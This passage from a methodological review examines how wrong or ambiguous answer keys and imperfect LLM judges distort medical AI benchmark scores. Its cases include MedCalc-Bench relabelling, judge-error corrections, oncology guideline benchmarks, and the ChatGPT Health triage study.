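Reviewing a random sample of agreements addresses this more directly. Suppose clinicians review 200 of the rule-copying model's 1,000 agreements and find 20 wrong labels, the expected number. An estimated 10% of the agreements are then shared errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. (This is a score interval, one of the methods the FDA guidance names.) The model's accuracy is therefore between about 85.1% and 93.4%, so a score of 100% is no longer credible.

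For the careful model, a sample of 200 of the 860 agreements would contain about one wrong label. That gives an interval of 0.1% to 2.8% for the rate of wrong labels, or between 1 and 24 shared errors among the 860. After evaluators also review all 140 disagreements, the model's accuracy is between about 93.1% and 95.4%. The two models' accuracy intervals barely overlap, so 340 reviews for the careful model and 200 for the rule-copying model are almost enough to separate them. Evaluators could not have separated the models by reviewing disagreements alone, however many they reviewed.

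### The relabelling of MedCalc-Bench

In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient note and computes one of 55 medical scores or measurements, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. To produce the labels for the first release, GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts applied the scoring rules. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

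In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test cases by running Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each, with web search and a tool for running code. They gave the model the note and the question but not the original label, and allowed it to answer "unknown". They generally accepted a new label only if at least four runs agreed, and did so for 887 cases. Of these new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown", so 286 of the original labels, or 27% of the test set, were suspect.

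Some of the errors were obvious on inspection. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook a patient's haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, a different blood protein, which made the resulting label indefensible. One script counted a component of the coma scale twice. Another question applied a correction for high blood glucose to a patient whose glucose was low.

Three physicians who co-authored the study then recomputed 50 of the answers, one physician per case, and in most cases saw neither label. The original label agreed with the physician's answer in 10 of the 50 cases (20%), and the new label agreed in 37 (74%). The average relative gap from the physician's answer was 73% for the original labels and 20% for the new ones.

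The 20% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because all 50 cases came from the 286 suspect ones, and Ye and colleagues ranked cases by the size of the disagreement before sampling. If the 50 were typical of the 286, about 229 of the original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The real figure could be higher, because no physician recomputed the 601 cases in which the old and new labels agreed, or the 160 for which the five runs did not produce a reliable label. In their estimate for the whole test, Ye and colleagues treated the two labels as within 5% of each other in all 761 of these cases, but that is known only for the 601.

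Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels for the 887 cases, 16 to 23 percentage points lower than against the revised labels. Nearly all the revised labels came from Gemini, so some of the improvement may reflect language models interpreting ambiguous notes in the same way. Some of the original labels that the audit marked as suspect were probably also right. The original and revised labels agreed in only 68% of cases, yet one model matched 69.4% of the originals, so it must have matched at least 15 of the suspect labels.

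Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 physician-labelled cases, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38% and the copy trained on the new labels scored 52%. The gap was about 9 points on all 887 cases, measured against the new labels, and about 1 point on other medical tests.

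For some questions, the physicians' comments suggest that no single number was right. Several notes covered weeks of illness, but the question did not specify which day to score. Converting methadone doses to morphine equivalents was another problem because the conversion factor has changed. Older US guidance multiplied a daily dose above 60 mg by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 329 mg under the current guidance. Relabelling cannot settle such a case unless the question specifies which edition of the guidance to use.

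### When a language model does the grading

A language model that grades free-text answers, known as an LLM judge, also makes mistakes. The rate that the judge reports is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

θ is the true rate of what the judge is meant to detect, such as unsafe answers, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity, and q₀ is its specificity. If q₁ and q₀ both equal 1 − e, the formula reduces to the one for wrong labels.

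*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much a judge can distort a rate. The study tested whether four models gave fewer overconfident answers when a prompt told them to list the missing evidence first. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, marked 49.3% of answers unsafe under the ordinary prompt and 24.7% under the missing-evidence prompt.

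Three physicians rated a separate set of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 66 answers they could assess, a majority of the physicians considered six (9%) unsafe. The judge flagged all six, a sensitivity of 1.00, but cleared only 33 of the 60 safe answers, a specificity of 0.55. By the formula, the judge should report a true unsafe rate of 9% as 0.09 × 1.00 + 0.91 × 0.45 = 0.50, or about 50%.

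Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For Afrasyab's ordinary prompt, the corrected rate is (0.493 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.55, or about 8%.

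That estimate is very uncertain. Its approximate variance is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In Afrasyab's study, the judge graded 1,200 answers, and clinicians rated 60 answers safe and 6 unsafe to measure the judge's accuracy. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from 0% to 36%. Grading more answers with the same judge would barely narrow the interval, because about 90% of the variance comes from estimating specificity from only 60 safe answers.

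With a judge this inaccurate, doing without one may require fewer clinician ratings. If the true unsafe rate is about 8%, clinicians would have to rate more than 1,000 safe answers to narrow the judge-based interval to 5 points either side. They could estimate the rate directly, with the same precision, by rating about 110 randomly chosen answers.

For the new prompt, the correction gives an impossible unsafe rate of −37%. The judge rated only 24.7% of answers unsafe, so it must have cleared at least 75% of the safe ones, compared with 55% in the physicians' sample. Its specificity therefore varies with the kind of answer, and some of the apparent safety gain may come from fewer false alarms. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a reduction of 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers they could assess.

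The new prompt probably changed the models' behaviour, though the size of the gain is unknown. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the unsafe rate rose to 79.8%, so the format alone did not explain the better scores.

### Comparing models with the same judge

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. The gap shrinks, but the better model still scores higher as long as J is positive. If the judge's accuracy differs between the models, the ranking can reverse, as it can when one model shares the answer key's errors.

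Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that J differed widely between the models being graded on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, so clinicians have to rate a sample of every model's answers.

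Fiedler also tested a method called PPI++, which avoids dividing by J:

estimate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the whole test − judge's rate in the sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts have little relation to the clinicians', λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the clinicians' ratings. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more reliable than the standard correction when the judge was poor.

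Few medical studies examine their judges this closely. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found 49 studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen had no human experts check the judge, and 36 did not test it for bias. Twenty-seven used only GPT models as judges. They warn that a judge from the same family as the model under test may have the same gaps in its knowledge. The judge would then approve the model's mistakes, and checking only the cases where the two disagree would miss them.

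Even when researchers check the judge, the results can be hard to interpret. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about cancer treatments. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 14.4% of conversations unsafe when the user's questions went against the evidence and 5.1% when they agreed with it. In a pilot of 88 conversations, the judge's overall rating of strong, moderate or weak matched the adjudicated rating only 72.7% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate for both kinds of question. If it was, the true difference is at least as large as the reported one. But if the judge was more likely to wrongly flag conversations that promoted unproven treatments, it may have created part of the difference.

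Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six judges with experts on German hospital documents. The judge that caught the most errors in letters to cancer patients missed 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical, and it raised many false alarms. The weakest judge missed 87% of these major or critical errors. When a relatively good judge replaced the experts in rating summaries, 57.2% of the ratings changed, and the judge generally rated accuracy too high and thoroughness too low.

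Judges also tended to favour text written by language models. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but one of the better judges did so in only 66.3%. Using such a judge to compare a model with clinicians would inflate the model's score. More detailed instructions made every judge's quality ratings less accurate, although they helped four of the six judges find more errors. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on the task and with the prompt they plan to use.

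Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges differed most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous. But the study's measure penalises a wrong rating more heavily on those items, and the average size of the judges' errors was slightly smaller there.

### An audit procedure

Evaluators should begin by saving the answer key and every model's answers, so that nobody can adjust either during the audit. They then divide the cases into those where at least one model disagrees with the key and those where all the models agree with it. Clinicians review all the disagreements, or a random sample if there are too many, and a random sample of the agreements. If every disagreement is reviewed, the number of wrong labels is estimated as:

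wrong labels = errors found in disagreements + agreements × share wrong in the sample

For the careful model above, this would be about 95 + 860 × 1/200, or 99, compared with the true 100. Evaluators who want to review more cases near a diagnostic threshold or with severe consequences should sample those cases separately and weight the results by how common they are in the full test.

The reviewers should not know the label, the models' answers, or whether a case is a disagreement, because they may defer to whatever they are shown. Evaluators can mix the cases and present them in random order. In an early check of MedCalc-Bench, a physician read the language model's criticisms of seven labels and agreed with all seven. That is weaker evidence than the later recomputations, in which the physicians usually worked out the answer without seeing either label.

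Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most among the agreements, where real errors may be rare. If only one label in a sample of 200 is wrong, reviewers who err in 5% of cases will reject about ten sound labels. A second clinician should therefore independently review every rejected label, along with some accepted ones so that the request doesn't reveal the first reviewer's decision. Repeating a few cases also helps identify unreliable reviewers. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a set of answers because that physician had marked 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set, and had given nearly identical explanations for most of them.

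Each reviewer should first answer the test question independently, with "cannot be determined" as an option, then list any other acceptable answers and rate the harm that a wrong answer could cause. Only after recording these does the reviewer see the label and the guideline, and judge whether the label follows the guideline correctly and whether it is right for this patient. A label can pass the first check and fail the second, as with the woman with iron deficiency. If a label fails, the reviewer should say whether the cause is a wrong fact, a programming error, missing information or the guideline itself, because each needs a different correction.

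Evaluators then correct the shared key and rescore every model. For cases without a clear answer, they can accept more than one answer or credit "cannot be determined". If they drop these cases, they should say so. The FDA guidance warns that discarding unclear test results is likely to bias estimates, and suggests calculating performance twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative.

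Published studies often leave out details readers need to judge the labels. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* found 33 studies that compared models with human labels. Clinicians wrote the labels in 22 of them, trained non-experts wrote them in ten, and one study did not say who wrote them. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 studies and found that they often gave incomplete information about datasets and data handling.

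That review used TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist that Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 apply to every type of study. In a report that follows it, evaluators should include at least these details of the audit:

- the guideline and its edition, and the versions of the code and answer key;
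- the reviewers' number and specialties, what they could see, how often they agreed before discussion, and how they settled disagreements;
- the number of cases available, the number reviewed and the number of wrong labels, separately for agreements and disagreements, with confidence intervals;
- each model's score before and after the corrections, and how unclear cases counted;
- the name, version and prompt of any LLM judge, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model.

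The FDA guidance recommends reporting results as fractions as well as percentages. Fractions are especially useful for small samples, since a sensitivity of 1.00 could come from 6 answers, as in Afrasyab's study, or from 600.

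## Studies that compare models with both guidelines and clinicians' decisions

A model that follows a guideline perfectly will still disagree with clinicians whenever they depart from it. Researchers can measure this disagreement by scoring a model against both the guideline and the clinicians' decisions. Cancer care suits the comparison because its guidelines are detailed and hospitals record the decisions of tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment.

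### ODBB: guideline questions and published cases

The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark (ODBB), from *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, has 2,005 items in two tracks. An automated pipeline, which uses a language model in five of its eight stages, produced 1,586 items from NCCN guidelines. The other 419 items come from published case reports of colorectal cancer, and their correct answers are the treatments the patients' doctors gave. The two tracks cover different patients, so ODBB cannot show how often the guideline and the doctors would disagree about the same person.

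A fixed program that uses no language model marks each answer correct, partial or incorrect. It first checks whether the model made the right kind of decision, such as treating the patient or asking for more information. If the model should ask, the program compares the facts the model requested with those in the answer key. If the model should act, its next step must have a word overlap of at least 0.35 with the guideline's wording. For case reports, the program compares lists of drugs. A correct answer needs an F1 score of at least 0.67, the right treatment aim and no contraindicated drug.

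The developers tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. The best on the guideline track, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 37.2% of items. All nine models failed on the same 35.7% of the guideline items and the same 66.4% of the case reports. The guideline results varied greatly by item type (the table omits a type with only three items).

| What the model should do | Items | No model right | Best single model |
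|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with two or more permitted treatments | 920 | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 47.4% | 24.1% |
| Send the patient to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77.2% | 14.0% |
| Choose the right pathway before starting on it | 110 | 64.5% | 19.1% |
| Ask for evidence to decide between pathways | 69 | 34.8% | 44.8% |

The developers conclude that current models can reason within a pathway but cannot tell which pathway applies, and that more training data is unlikely to fix this.

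### A blind spot or a faulty key?

Permitted alternatives cannot be the main reason that no model solved 35.7% of the guideline items. Models did better on the 920 items with several permitted treatments than on most others, and without those items the unsolved share would rise to 55.1%. A key that accepts only one of several permitted treatments could still mark a sound answer wrong. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, for example, the guideline permits two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, and the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses and tolerance of the drugs.

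It is also unclear which response is correct on these items. According to the benchmark's description, the model should choose the treatment that suits the patient. But the results include all 920 in the 84% of guideline items on which a model should request more information before acting, so an answer that is correct under one description would be wrong under the other.

The poor results on pathway choice may partly reflect caution. About 16% of the guideline items call for treating or redirecting the patient, but seven of the nine models did so on only 5% to 9% of items. They would have missed many of these items even if they had always identified the right pathway. Caution doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.5 treated or redirected on 27% of items and still solved only 14% of the transfers between sections and 19% of the pathway choices. Some of its errors could come from the word-overlap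 rule, which may reject a correct destination described in different words. All nine models were completely wrong on nine items, and the developers labelled six of those failures "ambiguous routing target", so more than one destination may have been defensible.

Partial marks are another weakness. On 481 of the 845 items that no model solved, all nine answers were marked partial. Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 93% of them. The developers stress that the oncologists endorsed all nine "incorrect" verdicts in the sample, but the count of unsolved items depends largely on partial verdicts. One oncologist disagreed with 9% of the partial verdicts and the other with 2.7%.

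Small error rates matter because an item no longer counts as unsolved if any of its nine answers deserves full marks. If each partial verdict had an independent 9% chance of being too harsh, 57% of the items with nine partial answers would have at least one such error. With a 2.7% chance, 22% would. Both percentages are probably too high, because errors on the same item tend to occur together and the answers to unsolved items averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content. The oncologists had also seen the program's verdicts, which may have swayed them, and the developers had told them not to question the key.

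In a separate audit, two other oncologists reviewed the answer key itself for 80 of the 845 unsolved items, without seeing any model answers. Both judged the key wrong on two items, and at least one judged it wrong on three in total (3.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 10.5%). Both could trace 76 of the 80 answers to the guideline. This is good evidence that plainly wrong labels do not explain most of the failures on the guideline track.

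However, the reviewers checked only whether the key's answer was correct, not whether another answer would also have been acceptable. They rated the key "correct or arguable" for the nine hardest items, and where a key is arguable, a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The audit also left out every item on which at least one model matched the key, so it could not find errors that the models shared with the key.

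Only three of the 80 audited items came from case reports, which supply a third of the unsolved items. The developers report that the reviewers rated case-report items markedly lower for correctness and for traceability to the guideline. The lower ratings are unsurprising, since doctors rarely publish a case in which standard treatment worked as expected. The scoring is also strict. If a patient received FOLFOX with bevacizumab and the model recommends CAPOX with bevacizumab, the F1 score is 0.5 and the answer counts as only partial, assuming the program treats FOLFOX and CAPOX as single entries. The 66.4% failure rate on case reports is therefore very weak evidence of a blind spot.

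The developers also suggest that some models are better at departing from guidelines when a patient's case warrants it, because the models rank differently on the two tracks. GLM-5, for example, falls from third on guidelines to ninth on case reports. But that ranking counts drugs of the same class as matches. With exact drug matching, GLM-5 is sixth, and the two Gemini models, which each gained two places under class matching, stay eighth and ninth. Reproducing an unusual treatment is also evidence of good judgement only if the treatment was better for that patient.

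### Pathway choice as a separate skill

The lung cancer experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence on pathway choice. In it, a language model and a rule program chose guideline scenarios from the same inputs. Given only a list of scenarios, the model agreed with the clinician's plan in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry rules to the prompt raised this to 59.5%, so part of the problem was missing information about when each pathway applies. The remaining gap between the model and the rule program was mostly in metastatic cancer, where the model reached 52.1% with the best prompt and the program reached 86.8%. In other patients the figures were 69.4% and 73.5%.

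These errors affected the final treatment less than one might expect. Agreement with the reference treatment plan fell by 4.7 points when the model, rather than the program, chose the scenario. It fell by 15.7 points when the model received all nine sets of guideline text instead of only the relevant one. Choosing the pathway is therefore a distinct step, and the small models that Lu and colleagues tested did worse at it than a program with the same information.

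The cases came from LungCURE, a benchmark that Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built from the records of 1,000 patients at more than ten Chinese hospitals and described in *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*. Senior clinicians set the cancer stage and treatment plan for each patient. In one task, the model works out the stage from the tumour's size and spread. In another, it receives the correct stage and recommends treatment, and in a third, it recommends treatment from the records alone.

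The best model that Hao and colleagues prompted directly got every part of the stage right in 61.5% of cases. Four of the seven general-purpose models that read images of the Chinese records matched the clinicians' prescriptions better without the correct stage than with it, even though knowing the stage should make treatment easier to choose. Llama 4 Maverick scored 20.9% with the correct stage and 40.3% without. Hao and colleagues drew three random subsets of cases independently, so differences between patients may explain some of these gaps. The results still make it hard to say how much a staging error harms the treatment recommendation.

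Hao and colleagues also built LCAgent, which uses fixed rules to select the guideline scenario before a language model recommends treatment. With Qwen3.5 on English image records, LCAgent raised agreement with the clinicians' prescriptions from 31.3% to 47.5%, but the similarity between the model's reasoning and the clinicians' fell from 39.4 to 12.9 out of 100. In Chinese, both measures improved. A single score for "agreement with clinicians" would not show whether a model matched the clinicians' decisions or their explanations.

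### Tumour boards and guidelines on the same patients

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) scored a model and a tumour board against the same guideline. The study covered 30 patients at one German hospital who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. A surgical oncologist determined the next step that the German guideline recommended for each patient, using the edition in force when the board met. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had access to the guideline documents, answered each case three times, and the study scored its most common answer.

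The model and the board each matched the guideline fully in 21 patients, or 70%, but not always in the same ones.

| | Board matched guideline | Board did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model matched guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model did not | 4 | 5 |

If the model's departures from the guideline were unrelated to the board's, the top left cell would contain about 15 patients on average. A count of 17 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Krollmann and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that both departed from the guideline in difficult or discretionary cases. The numbers are too small to establish this, but other results in the study also suggest it. The model matched the guideline in all ten patients with stage I cancer but in only five of the ten with stage II, where treatment often depends on individual risk.

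Some of the model's apparent errors may have been acceptable choices. The model made 14 major deviations in 90 separate answers, and six of these concerned further treatment after surgery that the guideline left optional. Krollmann and colleagues accept that more than one recommendation can follow the guideline for the same patient. Some of those six answers might have been counted as correct if the answer key had allowed a range of recommendations. There was only one patient for whom the board followed the guideline and the model's majority answer departed from it in a major way.

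A tumour board's decision can also be wrong, so in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues had two oncologists from other hospitals grade the board's decisions and two models' recommendations. The oncologists scored them from 1 to 5 for 100 patients in Croatia. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board averaged 4.14. In the other 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the averages were 4.79 and 4.34.

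The model's lead is less certain than these averages suggest. Its score is the mean of three grades for separate parts of the answer, while the board received one overall grade. On overall usefulness, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.50 in the second set of cases, only slightly above the board. The graders also disagreed widely about the board, with a weighted kappa of 0.17. One gave it an average of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a gap larger than the model's lead. They resolved their differences by discussion, but another pair of graders could easily have reached a different result. A model with a high average score can also still give dangerous answers. In one case, a model recommended an immunotherapy drug to a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the risk to the blood vessels.

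### Early colorectal cancer: scoring the clinicians too

After a doctor removes an early colorectal cancer through an endoscope, guidelines recommend surgery if the pathology report shows high-risk features. *Guideline adherence in surgical decisions for T1 colorectal cancer after endoscopic resection* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models and 29 clinicians decided whether 200 patients needed surgery, based on the patients' pathology reports. The correct answers came from the guideline.

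GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both did significantly better than the clinicians as a group. This fairly measures how well they applied the guideline to a report, although the models' prompt was built around the guideline and included two worked cases. If the clinicians worked from memory, their scores partly reflect how well they remembered the criteria.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the guideline's recommendations with the care patients had received. The two matched in 72.5% of cases overall, in 81.6% of cases where the guideline advised against surgery and in 65.5% where it advised surgery. These percentages imply that 39 patients did not have an operation that the guideline recommended and 16 had one that it advised against.

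Some of those 55 decisions were probably mistakes that could have serious consequences. Zeng and colleagues cite a death rate of 1.5% to 2.0% after such surgery, while leaving it out can allow the cancer to progress. But they also say that patients may refuse surgery, be unable to afford it or be too anxious to have it, and these reasons don't appear in a pathology report. A model that followed the guideline perfectly would score 100% against the guideline and 72.5% against the care delivered, but neither score would measure how many of the 55 patients received the right treatment.

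### Stroke: how case selection can remove the disagreement

Researchers sometimes avoid this conflict by keeping only cases in which the treatment given also followed the guideline. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, studied strokes caused by a blocked artery. The models chose among clot-dissolving drugs, a procedure to remove the clot, standard medical treatment and a diagnosis other than this kind of stroke. The label was the treatment recorded in the patient's file, and two senior clinicians independently checked whether it followed the guideline. They reviewed disagreements and ambiguous cases together and decided by consensus whether to include them.

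| Source of cases | Screened | Included |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, past cases | 1,228 | 1,055 (86%) |
| Second hospital, past cases | 938 | 721 (77%) |
| First hospital, new cases | 213 | 161 (76%) |
| Published case reports | 327 | 144 (44%) |

Yan and colleagues also excluded patients who had incomplete information or other urgent conditions, or who refused treatment. They acknowledge that this may have made the data tidier than real emergency care. Although these exclusions did not involve disputes about the guideline, each tends to remove patients for whom a guideline is hard to apply.

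Selection of this kind can raise a score without any change in the model. If a model is right in 90% of 80 clear-cut cases and 50% of 20 disputed ones, its accuracy is 82% overall but 90% when the disputed cases are excluded. The effect in the stroke study is unknown, but scores there were lower on harder cases. With a system that summarised the record and guided the model through the decision, the best accuracy was 85% at the first hospital, 81% at the second and 75% on the published case reports.

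After such a filter, the recorded treatment and the guideline should agree in nearly every case. The study's headline accuracy therefore reflects cases where doctors and the guideline agreed, and cannot show which a model would follow when they conflict. Unell and colleagues made a similar choice on a much smaller scale when they dropped two disputed cases from CancerGUIDE.

### Whether guideline training carries over to diagnosis

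Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, tested whether following guidelines and diagnosing patients draw on the same skills, so that training a model on one improves the other. They converted guideline recommendations into small programs and ran each program on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. Some questions changed one fact about a patient, such as age, and asked how the recommendation would change. They then trained two small models on this material and tested them on four benchmarks they had not used for training.

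The larger model, with 9 billion parameters, improved on all four benchmarks. On MedCaseReasoning, which asks for diagnoses from published case reports, the model's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 41.4%. It corrected 133 of its earlier errors and got 55 previously correct cases wrong, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On a set of hospital records, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.2%. Training on the plain text of guidelines instead lowered the average score across the four benchmarks from 53.3% to 48.5%.

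Training on guideline logic therefore seems to help with diagnosis, but the logic may not account for all of the gain. A comparison model, trained with rewards for reasoning consistent with retrieved guideline passages, achieved more than half of the gain without running any guideline programs, reaching 37.7% on MedCaseReasoning. A language model also wrote the worked explanations used in training, and these may have passed on medical knowledge that was not in the rules. A control model trained on the same number of medical questions from other sources would help separate these effects.

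The trained model still missed most of the diagnoses in MedCaseReasoning, and GPT-5 scored 55% without this training. The experiment also compares versions of the same model, so it does not show that, of two unrelated models, the one with the higher guideline score will be the better diagnostician.

### What a gap between the two references can mean

If the guideline and the clinicians' decisions agree in a share g of cases, a model's scores against the two can differ by at most 1 − g, because any answer to those cases is marked the same against both. For the early colorectal cancers, g is 72.5%, so the largest possible gap is 27.5 points. A model reaches that limit if it matches the guideline in every case where the two conflict, or matches the clinicians in every such case.

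A model can make poor choices and still have only a small gap between its two scores. In each of the 55 colorectal cases where the guideline and the clinicians disagreed, a model that answers yes or no must match one and miss the other. If it matched the guideline in 28 cases and the clinicians in 27, its two scores would be almost equal, even if it had chosen the worse option every time.

A model that agrees much more with the guideline than with clinicians may be avoiding lapses that clinicians make. It could equally be missing justified deviations, or the case file may leave out something the clinicians knew, such as a patient's refusal. A model that agrees more with clinicians may have learned local habits, or the answer key may accept only one of several permitted treatments. The person who applied the guideline to the case may also have made a mistake, and in the German study a single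 surgeon set the reference for all 30 patients.

Evaluators can start to distinguish these explanations by reporting the conflicting cases separately. Clinicians can then judge those cases from the full record, without knowing which source gave which answer, and can accept both answers. The colorectal patients would require 55 reviews. Persell's reviewers needed five minutes or less for each exception, so at that rate one clinician could finish in under five hours.

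## The ChatGPT Health triage study and its re-run

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public, including how urgently to see a doctor. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised seeking care less urgently than the label required. News sites reported the result within days, and AAFP, a US association of family doctors, cited the study in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The 52% figure depends on the labels of four test cases, and a later re-run with other models suggests that such rates also depend on how a model has to answer.

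### How three physicians set the labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 resulting vignettes. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and added or left out an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, giving 960 responses. It had to choose one of four letters:

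- A: monitor at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency department now.

The labels are partly guideline-derived and partly adjudicated. Ramaswamy compiled a file of 85 guideline citations from 58 professional bodies. He and two co-authors, all physicians, then independently assigned a triage level to each vignette, using the file and their own expertise. Their kappa was 0.90. Half the vignettes have one correct level, and the rest have two adjacent acceptable levels.

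According to the study's published supplement, either C or D counts as correct for 24 of the 30 vignettes with a range. These 24 include appendicitis, bleeding in the upper gut and a suspected mini-stroke, so advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) is marked correct even for these conditions. A program that always answered C would be right on 28 of the 30, or 93%, so ChatGPT Health's 96% on them is weak evidence of good judgement.

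### Where the 52% comes from

Only four vignettes have D as their single correct answer: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each vignette has 16 variants, giving 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate (33 of 64) is the average of two very different rates, 88% for asthma (28 of 32) and 16% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32).

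Testing 16 variants does little to make up for having only two diagnoses. In the peer review file published with the study, one reviewer objected that the variations barely affected the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 63%. But adding a third diagnosis that the model always got right would lower the rate to 33 of 96, or 34%, which is below that interval.

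After the first round of reviews, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this result separately from the 52%. The table shows how the rate would change depending on which cases count as emergencies.

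| Cases counted as emergencies | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis, as published | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| The same, plus the four textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 | 17% |
| Ketoacidosis only, with asthma relabelled "C or D" | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Asthma, ketoacidosis and every "C or D" vignette, all relabelled D | about 314 of 448 | 70% |

None of these figures is the true rate of missed emergencies. The 70% is especially harsh because it counts advice as a failure even where three physicians had considered it reasonable. But the spread between the figures shows how much the measured rate depends on where those physicians drew the line between "D" and "C or D".

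Two accounts of the study omitted or misstated some of these details. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, mentions the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions but not that the emergency figure comes from two diagnoses. It also credits the labels to "three independent physicians", although all three co-wrote the study. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, from the newsletter youcanknowthings, reported that more than half of the emergency cases "were told to stay home", but all 33 under-triaged responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

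Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) also misdescribed the study's figure for unnecessary urgency, reporting that the tool had wrongly told 64.8% of lower-risk patients to seek immediate care. In 64.8% of non-urgent responses, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than the label required, mostly a routine appointment. It sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

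### Why a kappa of 0.90 does not show that the labels are right

The three physicians worked from the same guideline file, so their agreement mainly shows that they applied it consistently. Suppose each physician independently chooses the level that the file supports in 95% of cases. Any two of them will then agree at least 90% of the time, and the majority will follow the file in more than 99% of cases. These figures do not depend on whether the file is correct. If it is wrong about one case in ten, the panel will adopt nearly all of those errors, and they will not be detectable from its kappa.

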